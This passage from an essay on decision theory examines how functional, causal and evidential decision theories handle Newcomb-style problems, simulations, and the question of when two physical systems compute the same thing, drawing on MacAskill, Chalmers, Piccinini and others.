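|---|---|
| F is a polynomial in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients | Some number of simulations reproduces F exactly, and every best policy is ratifiable |
| F is continuous (it has no jumps) | Simulations approximate F ever more closely, and some ratifiable policies of the approximate problems converge on the best policies |
| F is differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere) | There are self-locating beliefs that make every best policy ratifiable, even without a model of simulations |
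| F has jumps | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable |

"Reasonable" in the last row means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that may exist, thinks her act influences what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise. All the positive results also assume that the other parties randomise independently each time they act, and the paper shows that this assumption is necessary too.

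Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and has to make her choice on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates and 2 if both defect. Theodora resembles Dorothea but is less decisive. If Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora cooperates with probability 5/6 on each awakening, and in general

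F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

This formula describes a Theodora who runs three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening, copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. Over two awakenings there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is ratifiable and worth about 2.19 to her. Defecting with certainty is also ratifiable and is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability about 0.36 is ratifiable too, although it is the worst policy available, worth about 1.68. If Dorothea expects to cooperate 36% of the time, CDT gives her no reason to change. The theorem therefore guarantees that CDT permits the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will choose it. This problem does not arise in the version of Newcomb's problem with an exact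 simulation, because taking only B has the higher value whatever the agent expects to do.

### Predictors who do not simulate

The engineer scans the robot's chip and never runs its program, so there is no second register that the robot could mistake for its own. A robot that knows her method should set *c* to zero. It then takes both boxes, even though her forecast is as accurate as one from a laptop.

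Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. Whether she should think she might be something could depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction matches her behaviour. Their most general method, which needs no simulations, applies this idea by giving an agent more credence in being something the more strongly its behaviour responds to her policy. In a second version of the twins' story, F is a square root, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly. Under this method, Dorothea can still have credence 5/6 that she is Theodora on one of her awakenings.

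This 5/6 is hard to interpret as ordinary doubt about where one is. Suppose the twins wear different-coloured shoes and Dorothea can see her own. If she gives credence only to being someone who sees what she sees, she is certain that she is Dorothea, and CDT may no longer support the best policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow her to give credence to being someone with different observations. The number also isn't unique. If three simulations reproduce F, four also reproduce it when Theodora ignores one of them. Adding the fourth raises Dorothea's credence in being simulated from 6/7 to 8/9 but doesn't change which policies are ratifiable.

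The credences in the general method are better understood as a record of how much other things vary with the agent's policy. Someone has to supply the function F before the method can start, much as someone has to supply the logical arrows in FDT's graph. The method also does not distinguish a predictor from a lesion. If an agent's policy of smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, F can represent that dependence too, and the best policy by Cooper and colleagues' evidential standard is to refrain. An agent who considers only literal simulations avoids this problem, because a lesion does not simulate anyone.

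A related argument holds that the agent might even be an imagined version of itself. In a discussion of blackmail under *On Functional Decision Theory*, someone suggested that a victim who refuses to pay is very likely a merely counterfactual version of the person, since the blackmailer would foresee the refusal and not make the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and can't do anything that would make him merely hypothetical. His answer is convincing for versions that exist only in someone's reasoning, but not for a simulation, which exists and may be just as sure that it is real.

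### Simulations that care only about themselves

The calculation also assumed that the agent wants the real person to be rich even if she herself is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues make this assumption by giving all instances the same utility function. Suppose instead that she wants money only for herself, and that a simulation gets nothing when the real person opens a full box. If she is the simulation, filling box B is worth nothing to her, and if she is real, taking only B costs her $1,000. Her expected loss from taking only B is (1 − *c*) × $1,000, so she takes both boxes whenever *c* is below 1.

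The robot avoids this difficulty because both it and the run on the laptop aim to make money for the robot's owner. A human might avoid it by caring a little about the person she may be a simulation of. If she values a dollar for that person at a fraction *k* of a dollar for herself, taking only B is better when *c* × *k* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *c*) × $1,000. At *c* = 1/2, *k* only needs to be above 0.001.

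The twin prisoner's dilemma is a harder case. An agent who doesn't know which of the two rooms she is in, and who wants the payoff of whoever she turns out to be, gains $1,000 by defecting in either room. She cooperates only if she thinks she may be the twin and still wants what is best for the other prisoner. A selfish person has no obvious reason to combine these attitudes, yet FDT recommends that selfish twins cooperate.

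### Being unsure which kind of agent one is

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true or false, since some possible agents choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent hold fixed, under every supposition, that she follows FDT, and he finds no reason given for this. He is asking how best to formulate their theory, which he doesn't accept, as he thinks the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes.

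Yudkowsky and Soares's agent does not ask, "What if I used a different process to come to my decisions?" They argue that supposing a different function brings back the original difficulty, because the agent would also have to suppose that those who predict her actual function make different predictions.

In the robots' game, suppose the Oslo robot's program defects, and the robot considers running a cooperative program instead. Unless it supposes that the Lima robot's program changes too, it expects to cooperate alone, so it defects, as CDT recommends. Supposing an earlier change at their shared factory would change the Lima robot too, but not a robot that aliens built independently to compute the same function. To change that robot as well, one has to suppose that the old function itself returns something else, which is the impossible supposition one was trying to avoid.

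This argument applies only partly to Schwarz's proposal. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who examines the agent before filling the boxes would have found something different if the agent had been of a different kind, so an ordinary supposition gives the same answer as FDT. It does not do so for twins with separate origins. The argument therefore explains why Yudkowsky and Soares, who want cooperation in those cases, could not adopt Schwarz's wording, but it is no objection to someone who, like Schwarz, thinks that defecting is rational.

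The proposal also needs to specify what else varies with the kind of agent one is. If the agent treats being "the kind of agent who smokes" as evidence, she should conclude that she probably has the lesion, and refrain from smoking. If she lets only the effects of her make-up vary, she smokes, but this is close to treating her choice as an intervention on her circuitry, which also leaves an independent twin unchanged.

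### Source code that depends on policy

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X, although it felt able to take Y. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have taken Y, it seems to need a possible world in which A returns Y, but no such world is logically coherent. Taylor thinks that no good account of such worlds exists and that reasoning about them soon leads to a contradiction.

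One of her alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the agent doesn't know what it will do. It compares statements of the form "if I take X, then Q follows", reading them as material conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" clause is false or the "then" clause is true. It then picks the act with the highest guaranteed payoff.

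This reading causes a problem for an agent that becomes certain of its act too early. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and is already certain that it will take the $5. The conditional "if I take the $10, something terrible will happen" is then true because the agent will not take the $10. So it takes the $5, and its certainty proves correct. Taylor also saw a drawback in the conditionals' dependence on what the agent has not yet worked out, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

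She came to prefer the view that source code depends on policy. A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to an act, and source code is one way of writing a policy down. Two different policies cannot have the same code. If the robot had taken Y on seeing A, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, perhaps B, and it would never have seen A. The robot's mistake was to imagine a different act while holding fixed what it had read about itself.

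The drawback is that what the robot saw earlier depends on what it would do later. A robot that supposes its code is B should also suppose that its programmers wrote B, and that something in their history led them to. Taylor accepts that the difference must ultimately come from initial conditions, the laws of physics, random events or which agent in the world the robot is.

The argument against supposing a different function is weaker against Taylor's approach than against Schwarz's wording. Taylor changes the history that produced the code, so a predictor who reads the code reads B, and every robot from the same factory may also run B. But this doesn't extend to an alien robot that runs A, because A still returns X on that input and nothing in the first robot's history explains why the alien's code should differ.

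A commenter on Taylor's post raises the opposite worry, that too much changes. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between left, which has always given a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most likely world containing such code might be very different from the real one, and going right there might give 100. The commenter imagines agents with a built-in exception, such as "go right if you have done so on at most a tenth of your turns". If some of these agents live in worlds with very high rewards, the real agent might imitate them and keep going right about a tenth of the time, averaging 9.5 instead of 10.

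Taylor agreed that such worlds may be problematically strange, but replied that it is easier to imagine that an agent that goes right is not purely maximising its payoff than to imagine that maximising the payoff means going right. She also expected her view to have much in common with EDT, since both hold that a choice bears on what sort of agent one is. The commenter found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still thought it would fail in the repeated game. Taylor did not give a full decision procedure, and she has since written that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

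### Being unsure whether the past settles the act

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* examines what the agent believes about the past, rather than her identity or program. It starts from a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which an agent who is certain that the world is deterministic either raises her arm or keeps it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together guarantee that she keeps it down.

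| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't influence P, and raising her arm pays $9 more whether or not P is true, so a standard version of CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises it, P was false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P was true and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

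In his diagnosis, CDT credits an act with payoffs in situations that the agent knows cannot occur. When she considers raising her arm in a world where P is true, CDT has her imagine the same past with a small violation of the laws, as in Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Kment proposes that she should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and their relation to the past. She should then evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. He proves that this amounts to a weighted average:

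value of act A = *w* × (EDT's value of A, if unaffected facts settle whether she does A) + (1 − *w*) × (CDT's value of A, if they do not)

Here *w* is her confidence that unaffected facts settle the matter, given that they allow A.

In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation therefore depends on the agent's view of determinism. Suppose she thinks box B is 50% likely to be full if nothing settles her choice in advance. Suppose she is also 10% confident that the past settles her choice, with one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely. Each act is then allowed in the 90% of cases where the past doesn't settle her choice and in the 5% where the past requires that act, so *w* is 5/95, or about 5.3%.

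| Confidence that the past settles her choice | Value of B alone | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 10% | about $525,800 | about $475,200 |
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

On these assumptions, she should take only box B if her confidence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%. Few people are more than about 99.8% confident that determinism is false, so under this rule most people should take one box.

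Kment must reject the dominance argument for taking both boxes. He points out that Ahmed's bet gives a separate reason to reject it, since raising the arm dominates but is sure to lose a dollar. Joyce responds to a similar bet by claiming that an agent has no real choice if the past settles her act, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that the past does not settle it. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. On Joyce's reasoning, it seems that even someone who is almost certain determinism is true should bet against it, which is hard to accept.

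A more serious objection is that the values jump between the first and last rows of the table. Suppose the agent is certain that the past fixes only a 99% chance of what she will do, then a 99.9% chance, and so on. Under Kment's rule, taking only B stays at $500,000 and taking both boxes stays at $501,000. Once she becomes certain that the past fixes her act completely, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this follows from assessing each act on the assumption that unaffected facts allow it. If she is certain that the past settles her act, "the past allows me to take only B" means the same as "I will take only B", which is strong evidence that B is full. If some chance remains, the past allows both acts, so the assumption gives her no evidence about whether B is full.

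This explains where the jump comes from but doesn't make it easier to believe. Under Kment's rule, a robot that knows its program and input fully determine its act should take only box B. If it instead becomes certain that there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a truly random bit flip in its register, it should take both boxes. The engineer's forecast is about as accurate as before, and it seems strange that such a small chance should reverse what the robot ought to do.

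Under Kment's rule, a believer in determinism also gets EDT's answer in cases where FDT gives a different one. If she is certain that the past settles whether she smokes, and smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, she should refrain, as in simple versions of EDT. The rule's answer depends on whether the agent thinks her acts are settled, whereas FDT's depends on whether her act is correlated with a prediction or with a lesion.

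## When two physical systems count as running the same computation

FDT treats a predictor differently from a lesion because the predictor computes what the agent computes and the lesion does not. So to apply the theory, an agent needs to know which systems compute the same thing as she does. This was easy for the two warehouse robots, because one manufacturer installed the same program in both. It is harder when the other system is a person making a forecast, or a program that someone else wrote. Some critics of FDT doubt that there is a right answer in such cases about whether the two systems compute the same thing.

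### MacAskill's argument

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT's recommendations are indeterminate. His argument has three premises:

1. FDT lets an agent take account of a non-causal correlation only if the system at the other end runs her algorithm, or one related to it in the right way.
2. A physical process runs a particular algorithm only relative to some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
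3. No fact makes one interpretation the correct one, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

If the premises are true, there is no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, even when the predictor simulated her. FDT then recommends taking only box B on one interpretation of the simulation and taking both boxes on another.

MacAskill supports the second premise with a calculator from a foreign land. It is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in that country write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only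 in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about which description is right.

The example doesn't show that FDT's advice would change. If the sum were 7337, the ordinary calculator would show 7337 and the foreign one −7337, whatever the minus sign means, because both do the addition. A commenter on MacAskill's essay similarly argues that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a reversible relabelling turns one's behaviour into the other's. An agent whose simulation answers in French can still compare the case where the two answer "one-box" and "une boîte" with the case where they answer "two-box" and "deux boîtes".

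The agent does need to know the relabelling. Suppose the factory wired the Lima robot backwards, so that in the twins' game it defects when its register holds 0 and cooperates when it holds 1. Under do(OUTPUT = 0), the Oslo robot cooperates, the Lima robot defects, and the owner in Oslo gets nothing. Under do(OUTPUT = 1), the Oslo robot defects, the Lima robot cooperates, and the owner in Oslo gets $1,001,000. FDT therefore recommends defecting. We can say that the Lima robot runs the same program with a crossed wire, or that it runs the program and then reverses the answer. Both descriptions predict the same movements and payoffs.

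MacAskill's argument therefore works only if some interpretations group physical events differently, rather than just labeling them differently. Philosophers of computation have long debated whether such interpretations are available.

### Whether a rock runs a program

Hilary Putnam proposed an early and influential account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, now called the simple mapping account. We must be able to match the system's physical states to the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the computational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how little this requires with a rock that warms in the morning sun. Its temperature rises through T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we match T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock runs through 0101, as a device that keeps switching a bit would.

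In 1988 Putnam turned this into a general argument, which Chalmers (1996) sets out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules about which state follows which. Putnam considers one that alternates between states A and B, and an arbitrary object from 12:00 to 12:07. The object's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam groups all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes together as A, and the rest as B. The object then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and outputs. John Searle reached a similar conclusion by arguing that an observer's interpretation determines what a system computes.

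If the simple mapping account were correct, a wall in the Oslo warehouse could count as running the robot's program. MacAskill makes this point with the US economy. If some process in the economy happens to match the agent's algorithm, then when she supposes that her algorithm returns a different answer, she must also suppose a different economy. That could change the value of her options for reasons that have nothing to do with her choice.

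Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping describes only what the object happened to do. An object that really implements an automaton must move to the right next state whenever it is in a given state, even if its surroundings differ slightly. It must also have states corresponding to parts of the automaton that this run never reached. A rock that follows ABABABA by coincidence meets neither requirement.

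Chalmers then finds that these requirements are still too easy to meet. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings implements every automaton that has no inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but an object that keeps a record of its inputs can still meet the requirements too easily. For example, suppose a machine tests whether each number it receives is prime and outputs 0 either way. A simple device that always outputs 0 would count as implementing the machine if the device also had a dial and a record of its inputs.

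Chalmers's solution uses computations whose states have many separate parts, each of which changes according to the states of the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and these regions must affect each other in the corresponding way. Very few objects have the right structure for a complex computation of this kind, so the wall doesn't run the robot's program.

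*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited period. A trace is the sequence of states the program goes through on one run. This would not help a critic of FDT much, because someone can match the wall to the robot's run only after seeing the run, and the match can't be used to predict what the wall will do on the next input. The philosopher Jack Copeland argued against Putnam that a genuine mapping must stay fixed while one uses it to describe what the system does next.

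A harder problem for FDT is that Chalmers's conditions still allow one system to implement many computations. We can accurately describe the Oslo robot as a device that updates billions of memory cells, as a program that compares payoffs, or as something that takes in a description of a game and puts out a bit. An agent who sets "the output of her computation" has to know which computation is meant, because each is shared by a different set of systems.

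### Faulty adders

FDT also needs a fact about what counts as an error, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that two calculators must agree insofar as neither makes one. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes a device a faulty adder rather than a device that correctly computes some other function. A calculator that shows 7337 for 6288 + 1048 could be a broken adder, or it could be correctly computing a function that matches addition except on this pair of numbers.

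Accounts like Chalmers's, which look only at causal structure, make it hard to call a device broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a computer meant to compute a function *f* gives a different answer, its causal process still matches some function *g*, so it counts as computing *g*. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account avoids this problem. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing states according to a rule, so the system miscomputes if a part malfunctions. Rocks and hurricanes compute nothing on this account, because their parts have no such function.

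This lets us say that the Oslo robot, after being struck by a cosmic ray, still runs the same program as the Lima robot. But a calculator's purpose depends on who built it and why. If the account relies on such facts, two physically identical machines with different histories might run different computations, and FDT's recommendations would depend on a twin's origin even where they did not depend on its behaviour.

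The semantic account instead ties computation to meaning. Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have semantic properties, which stomachs and hurricanes lack. If the meaning of the minus sign is part of what the foreign calculator computes, then how people in that country use the sign can settle MacAskill's question. But that is the wrong kind of fact for FDT, because whether to cooperate with a foreign twin shouldn't depend on how its owners read its display.

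Anderson and Piccinini proposed another account in 2024, the robust mapping account, which requires each physical state matched to a computational state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state does. The warming rock fails because its temperature reveals whether it is at the first 1 or the second, which the bit does not. The commentary *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* notes that this account is independent of the mechanistic one and can be combined with Shagrir's. The robust mapping account gives a principled reason to exclude rocks but leaves the question of errors to a separate theory.

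### Three grades of sameness

Even if philosophers agreed on when a system computes, they would still have to decide how similar two computations must be to count as the same. There are at least three possible standards:

- **Same process.** The two systems go through the same steps on this input.
- **Same function.** They give the same output as each other on every input, perhaps by different steps.
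- **Same answer.** They give the same output on this input, whatever they do on others.

Chalmers's prime-testing machine and the device that always outputs 0 compute the same function by different processes. Yudkowsky and Soares define their notion of dependence in terms of systems that compute the same function, and say that their calculators may differ in design. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, refers to "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function". But the twins in Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma reason "using the same considerations", which suggests the same process. Exact twins meet all three standards, so the example does not show which one matters.

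The standards disagree when the twin is not an exact copy. Suppose the Oslo robot's program works out its answer by comparing payoffs, and its owner knows what kind of robot it faces in Lima.

| What the Lima robot runs | If "same" means same process | If "same" means same function | If "same" means same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A program that reaches the same outputs by different steps | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
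| The same program, except in games with three or more players | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| A program that always returns "cooperate" | Defect | Defect | Cooperate, if the Oslo robot does |

The last row shows that "same answer" is too loose a standard. Against a robot that always cooperates, defecting earns the Oslo owner an extra $1,000. An agent who is still deciding also can't use this standard, because she can't know whether the other robot will match her answer until she has one.

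The "same function" criterion is too strict in the third row. The two programs differ only in games nobody is playing, and in this game they go through identical steps. It seems absurd that a rule for three players should affect whether to cooperate with one other player.

"Same process" gives a sensible answer in that row, but the answer depends on how finely we describe the steps. If the robots have different processors, two copies of one program go through different steps at the level of the chip. The copies match if we describe the steps more coarsely, but a description as coarse as "reads the game, returns a bit" also fits the robot that always cooperates.

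The process also matters when an agent supposes that its function returned a different output. Mathematicians usually identify a function with its list of inputs and outputs, so a function with one different output is a different function. To suppose that the same function returned something else, the agent must identify it in another way, such as by the procedure that computes it. Imagine that a robot in Lima looks up its answer in a stored table that agrees with the Oslo program on every input. The table could have had a different entry. If an engineer filled it in by running the Oslo program, a different output in Oslo would have produced a different table. If she filled it in by guessing, supposing a different output in Oslo gives no reason to suppose a different entry in Lima.

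Schwarz raises a related difficulty. Suppose FDT returns one act for one problem and another act for a second. If an agent supposes a different output for the first, can she hold the output for the second fixed? If not, she might have to choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other. Whether she can hold it fixed depends on whether the same steps produce both outputs, which is again a question about process.

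### Doing without the abstract object

These questions remain even if we don't treat computations as objects, because an FDT agent still needs some way to tell which things depend on her output. Yudkowsky and Soares are agnostic about whether such objects exist. That answers someone who objects that they don't, but it doesn't answer MacAskill.

Vladimir Nesov proposed doing without the abstract computation in an exchange with Wei Dai in the comments on *Decision theory*. Dai had described a mathematician's head as carrying out a physical computation, which is logically correlated with an abstract one that represents her mind, which in turn is correlated with the mathematics she is considering. Nesov replied that calling two similar plants instances of one platonic plant only confuses matters. When we call them similar, we mean that our representations of them largely match. Likewise, he said,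 we can relate the processes in two heads directly.

Nesov also warned that the abstract description can hide how hard it is to establish a match. In some cases nobody will ever know whether two programs produce the same results on all inputs, and he considered the question effectively meaningless there. This counts against "same function" as a standard, since no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. Dai had no objection to Nesov's explanation. He thought Nesov had taken "platonic computation" to mean the mathematical function that a program denotes, while Dai and others meant the abstract workings of a mind, as opposed to the movement of its particles.

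Relating the processes directly removes the output node from the agent's graph and leaves only the two registers. If she sets her own, Pearl's method leaves the other unchanged unless an arrow runs from hers to it. Her twin would need an arrow in the opposite direction, and a single graph cannot contain both. Each could draw her own graph with the arrow running from her register to the other, but the arrow would then represent what she treats as depending on her choice rather than a fact that both can find in a shared graph. Nesov's proposal still needs a standard of similarity, because plants can match in leaf shape and differ in height.

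Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, accepts some of this subjectivity. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, he points out that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and suggests that suppositions about logic might be subjective in the same way. He grants that more indeterminacy is still worse. He also thinks we need facts about which computations are running to answer other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, so MacAskill's third premise would cause problems well beyond decision theory.

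### Pragmatic FDT

A recent variant called pragmatic FDT replaces the question "Is this the same algorithm?" with a search for matches that an agent can test and use. The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her default.
2. She looks for likely matches between her own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each match, she finds the way of choosing that would be best if the match held. She weights the result by the probability that it does hold, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT supposes.
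4. She adopts the best of these if it is worth more than the default, and otherwise keeps the default.

A match consists of two reversible relabellings, *σ* for inputs and *τ* for outputs, such that

g(*σ*(x)) = *τ*(f(x))

where f is the agent's process and g is the other one. The match need not cover every input. If two negotiators respond alike to a low offer and differ in everything else, the agent can use that one similarity. She looks for matches with ordinary methods, such as comparing source code, feeding both systems many inputs in the hope of making them diverge, or running randomised trials on someone who claims to be a predictor.

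These tests rule out rocks, because a mapping built after the fact from one run will fail on the next input. They also rule out the US economy, because nobody can say which changes in it would correspond to which of the agent's choices. Finally, they distinguish a simulation of the agent from her genes. If we give her a series of different problems, the simulation's answers vary as hers do, while her genes stay the same.

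The comparison in the last step needs correcting, however. Let *m* be the chance that the Lima robot matches the Oslo robot, and *q* the chance that the Lima robot cooperates if it doesn't match. Cooperating is worth *m* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *m*) × *q* × $1,000,000. If the Oslo robot uses *q* as its forecast of the Lima robot's choice, as CDT would, it values defecting, the default, at *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. When *q* is above 99.9%, the default wins even if the match is certain, so a robot that trusted its twin to cooperate would defect. The fix is to evaluate defecting under the match as well. The match then contributes only *m* × $1,000 to the value of defecting, and cooperating is better whenever *m* exceeds 0.001, whatever *q* is. FDT gives the same threshold.

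Weighting by probability also helps with another of MacAskill's objections, that FDT's advice changes abruptly for no good reason. He imagines a physical process that influences both whether people take one box and whether box B is full. If the process fills the box directly, FDT treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If another agent looks at the process and fills the box according to the choice she expects, FDT recommends taking only box B. He then imagines a series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation.

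As several commenters replied, every theory that maximises expected value switches abruptly when one option overtakes another, but the options are normally worth almost the same at that point. Assume the predictor is right 99% of the time if the match holds. If sameness is all or nothing, taking B alone jumps from being worth $1,000 less than taking both to being worth $979,000 more once the two systems count as the same. Under the weighted rule, the difference is *m* × $980,000 − $1,000, which grows smoothly with *m* and passes zero when *m* is about 0.1%.

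MacAskill also points out that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Pragmatic FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's nationality doesn't depend on her choice. MacAskill thinks this abandons much of FDT's motivation, since the intuition for taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski is content for a theory to recommend taking both boxes in some such cases. But he suggests that a Scottish agent's reasoning may overlap with that of other Scots. If 10% of them read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps explain why she takes both boxes, then supposing that she takes one might mean supposing that those 10% do too, though this may not be enough to change the prediction.

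I think pragmatic FDT is a good method for an agent who faces copies and simulators, but it doesn't define what the agent is looking for. The tests show how two systems vary over different inputs. FDT depends on what the other system would do if the agent's process returned a different answer on the same input, and no test can show that directly. Agreement over many inputs is evidence that both systems use the same reasoning, but it doesn't determine how much of the reasoning they must share to count as running the same computation.

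### Whether CDT has the same problem

To apply CDT, we have to specify what counts as "the act", which is not always obvious. Suppose the robot's register holds 0 if it will take box B alone and 1 if it will take both boxes. After the program has finished but before the arm moves, a sensor reads the register and fills box B if and only if the value is 0. If the act is the value in the register, CDT recommends a 0, because a 0 brings $1,000,000 and a 1 brings $1,000. If the act is the movement of the arm, CDT recommends taking both boxes, because box B is already full or empty when the arm moves.

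The verdict therefore depends on where we place the act node, much as it did in Spohn's treatment of the toxin puzzle. But this problem is milder than FDT's, because the candidates for the act are a few events along one causal chain, and everyone can agree on what each of them causes. Whichever event we choose, neither the Lima robot's register nor a forecast made an hour earlier would depend on what the Oslo robot does now.

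Demski repeats Yudkowsky's point that CDT also takes its causal graph as given, without explaining how the agent learned it. He also doubts that the arrows FDT needs are always harder to learn than CDT's. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. This is a fair point about learning, but the robot's conclusion would still be false by CDT's standards. An engineer could show this by altering a register in one computer and checking that the corresponding register in the other did not change.

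Demski also suggested that, because physics is mathematics, any supposition about physical events must ultimately be a supposition about mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. The change may break a physical law, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and gave up the argument.

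Some versions of CDT also face FDT's problem. An agent who takes only box B because she might be the simulation has to decide what counts as a simulation of her. If the predictor used a rough sketch of her reasoning, she needs to know whether it is close enough to her actual reasoning that she could be the sketch. She has to choose among the same grades, and her choice affects her credence that she is the simulation.

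### What would settle the matter

MacAskill says the best response to him would be a compelling account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, one that also gives Yudkowsky and Soares the answers they want. These demands can conflict. Someone could define "the same computation" as whatever makes taking one box the right choice, but then FDT's success in Newcomb's problem would not be evidence for FDT. An account as permissive as simple mapping would make FDT's advice depend on walls and economies.

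The accounts of Chalmers, Piccinini and Shagrir avoid the first fault because these philosophers developed them to explain minds and computers and had no stake in Newcomb's problem. None of the accounts was meant to identify which of an agent's many computations she decides with. An account that did so would have to pick a level of description for a reason that doesn't involve payoffs.

Calculators and compilers would be a good place to develop an account of when two systems run the same computation. Engineers already judge when two programs are equivalent for some purpose, and they can check those judgements in cases that don't involve decision theory. Someone could set the standard there and then apply it to a twin who reaches the same answer by a different method. FDT's verdict on that twin would then follow from the standard, even if FDT's defenders disliked it.

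## When the hardware departs from the computation

Two robots running the same program, by any standard of sameness, can still act differently because hardware can fail. An agent has to allow for the possibility that a register holds something other than what the program returns, both when she infers a computation's output and when she decides what to do.

### Inferring the answer from faulty devices

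Suppose three calculators work out the same sum, and two show 17 while the third shows 18. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 17. In a discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a post about his earlier theory, Yudkowsky used this example to argue that the answer to a sum behaves like a cause of what the calculators display.

To see how strong the evidence is, suppose that 17 and 18 are equally likely before anyone looks, and that each calculator independently shows the wrong one of the two numbers 1% of the time.

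- If the answer is 17, the chance of these displays is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.009801.
- If the answer is 18, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099.

If each calculator has an error rate of 1%, two displays of 17 and one of 18 are 99 times more likely when the answer is 17 than when it is 18, so 17 is correct with a probability of 99%. The 18 cancels out one 17, which leaves the same evidence as a single calculator showing 17. At an error rate of 10%, the probability falls to 90%, and at 50% the displays carry no information. The displays are also evidence about what other calculators will show. At the 1% error rate, a fourth calculator of the same kind would show 17 with a probability of about 98%.

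This assumes that the calculators fail independently. If the two that show 17 contain the same chip and always fail together, they count as one calculator, and the evidence for 17 and 18 is evenly balanced.

The natural graph for this reasoning has a node for the true answer, with an arrow to each unreliable display. Yudkowsky suspected that his own brain used this graph, but he thought a more principled one might exist. In the alternative, each calculator correctly carries out some calculation, and we are uncertain which one. A stuck gate in the third calculator, for example, might make it add 9 and 9 instead of 8 and 9. Both graphs imply that the answer is probably 17. In the natural graph, however, the faulty calculator's display still depends on 8 + 9, only less reliably, while in the alternative it depends on a different sum.

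The same discussion shows why a decision-maker should treat a display as a physical event, not a piece of mathematics. The post describes a version of transparent boxes with a predictor who never errs. She simulates the agent to see whether it will take only box B on seeing it full. She also computes whether a very distant digit of pi is zero, which the agent thinks has a 10% chance. She fills box B if exactly one of these is true.

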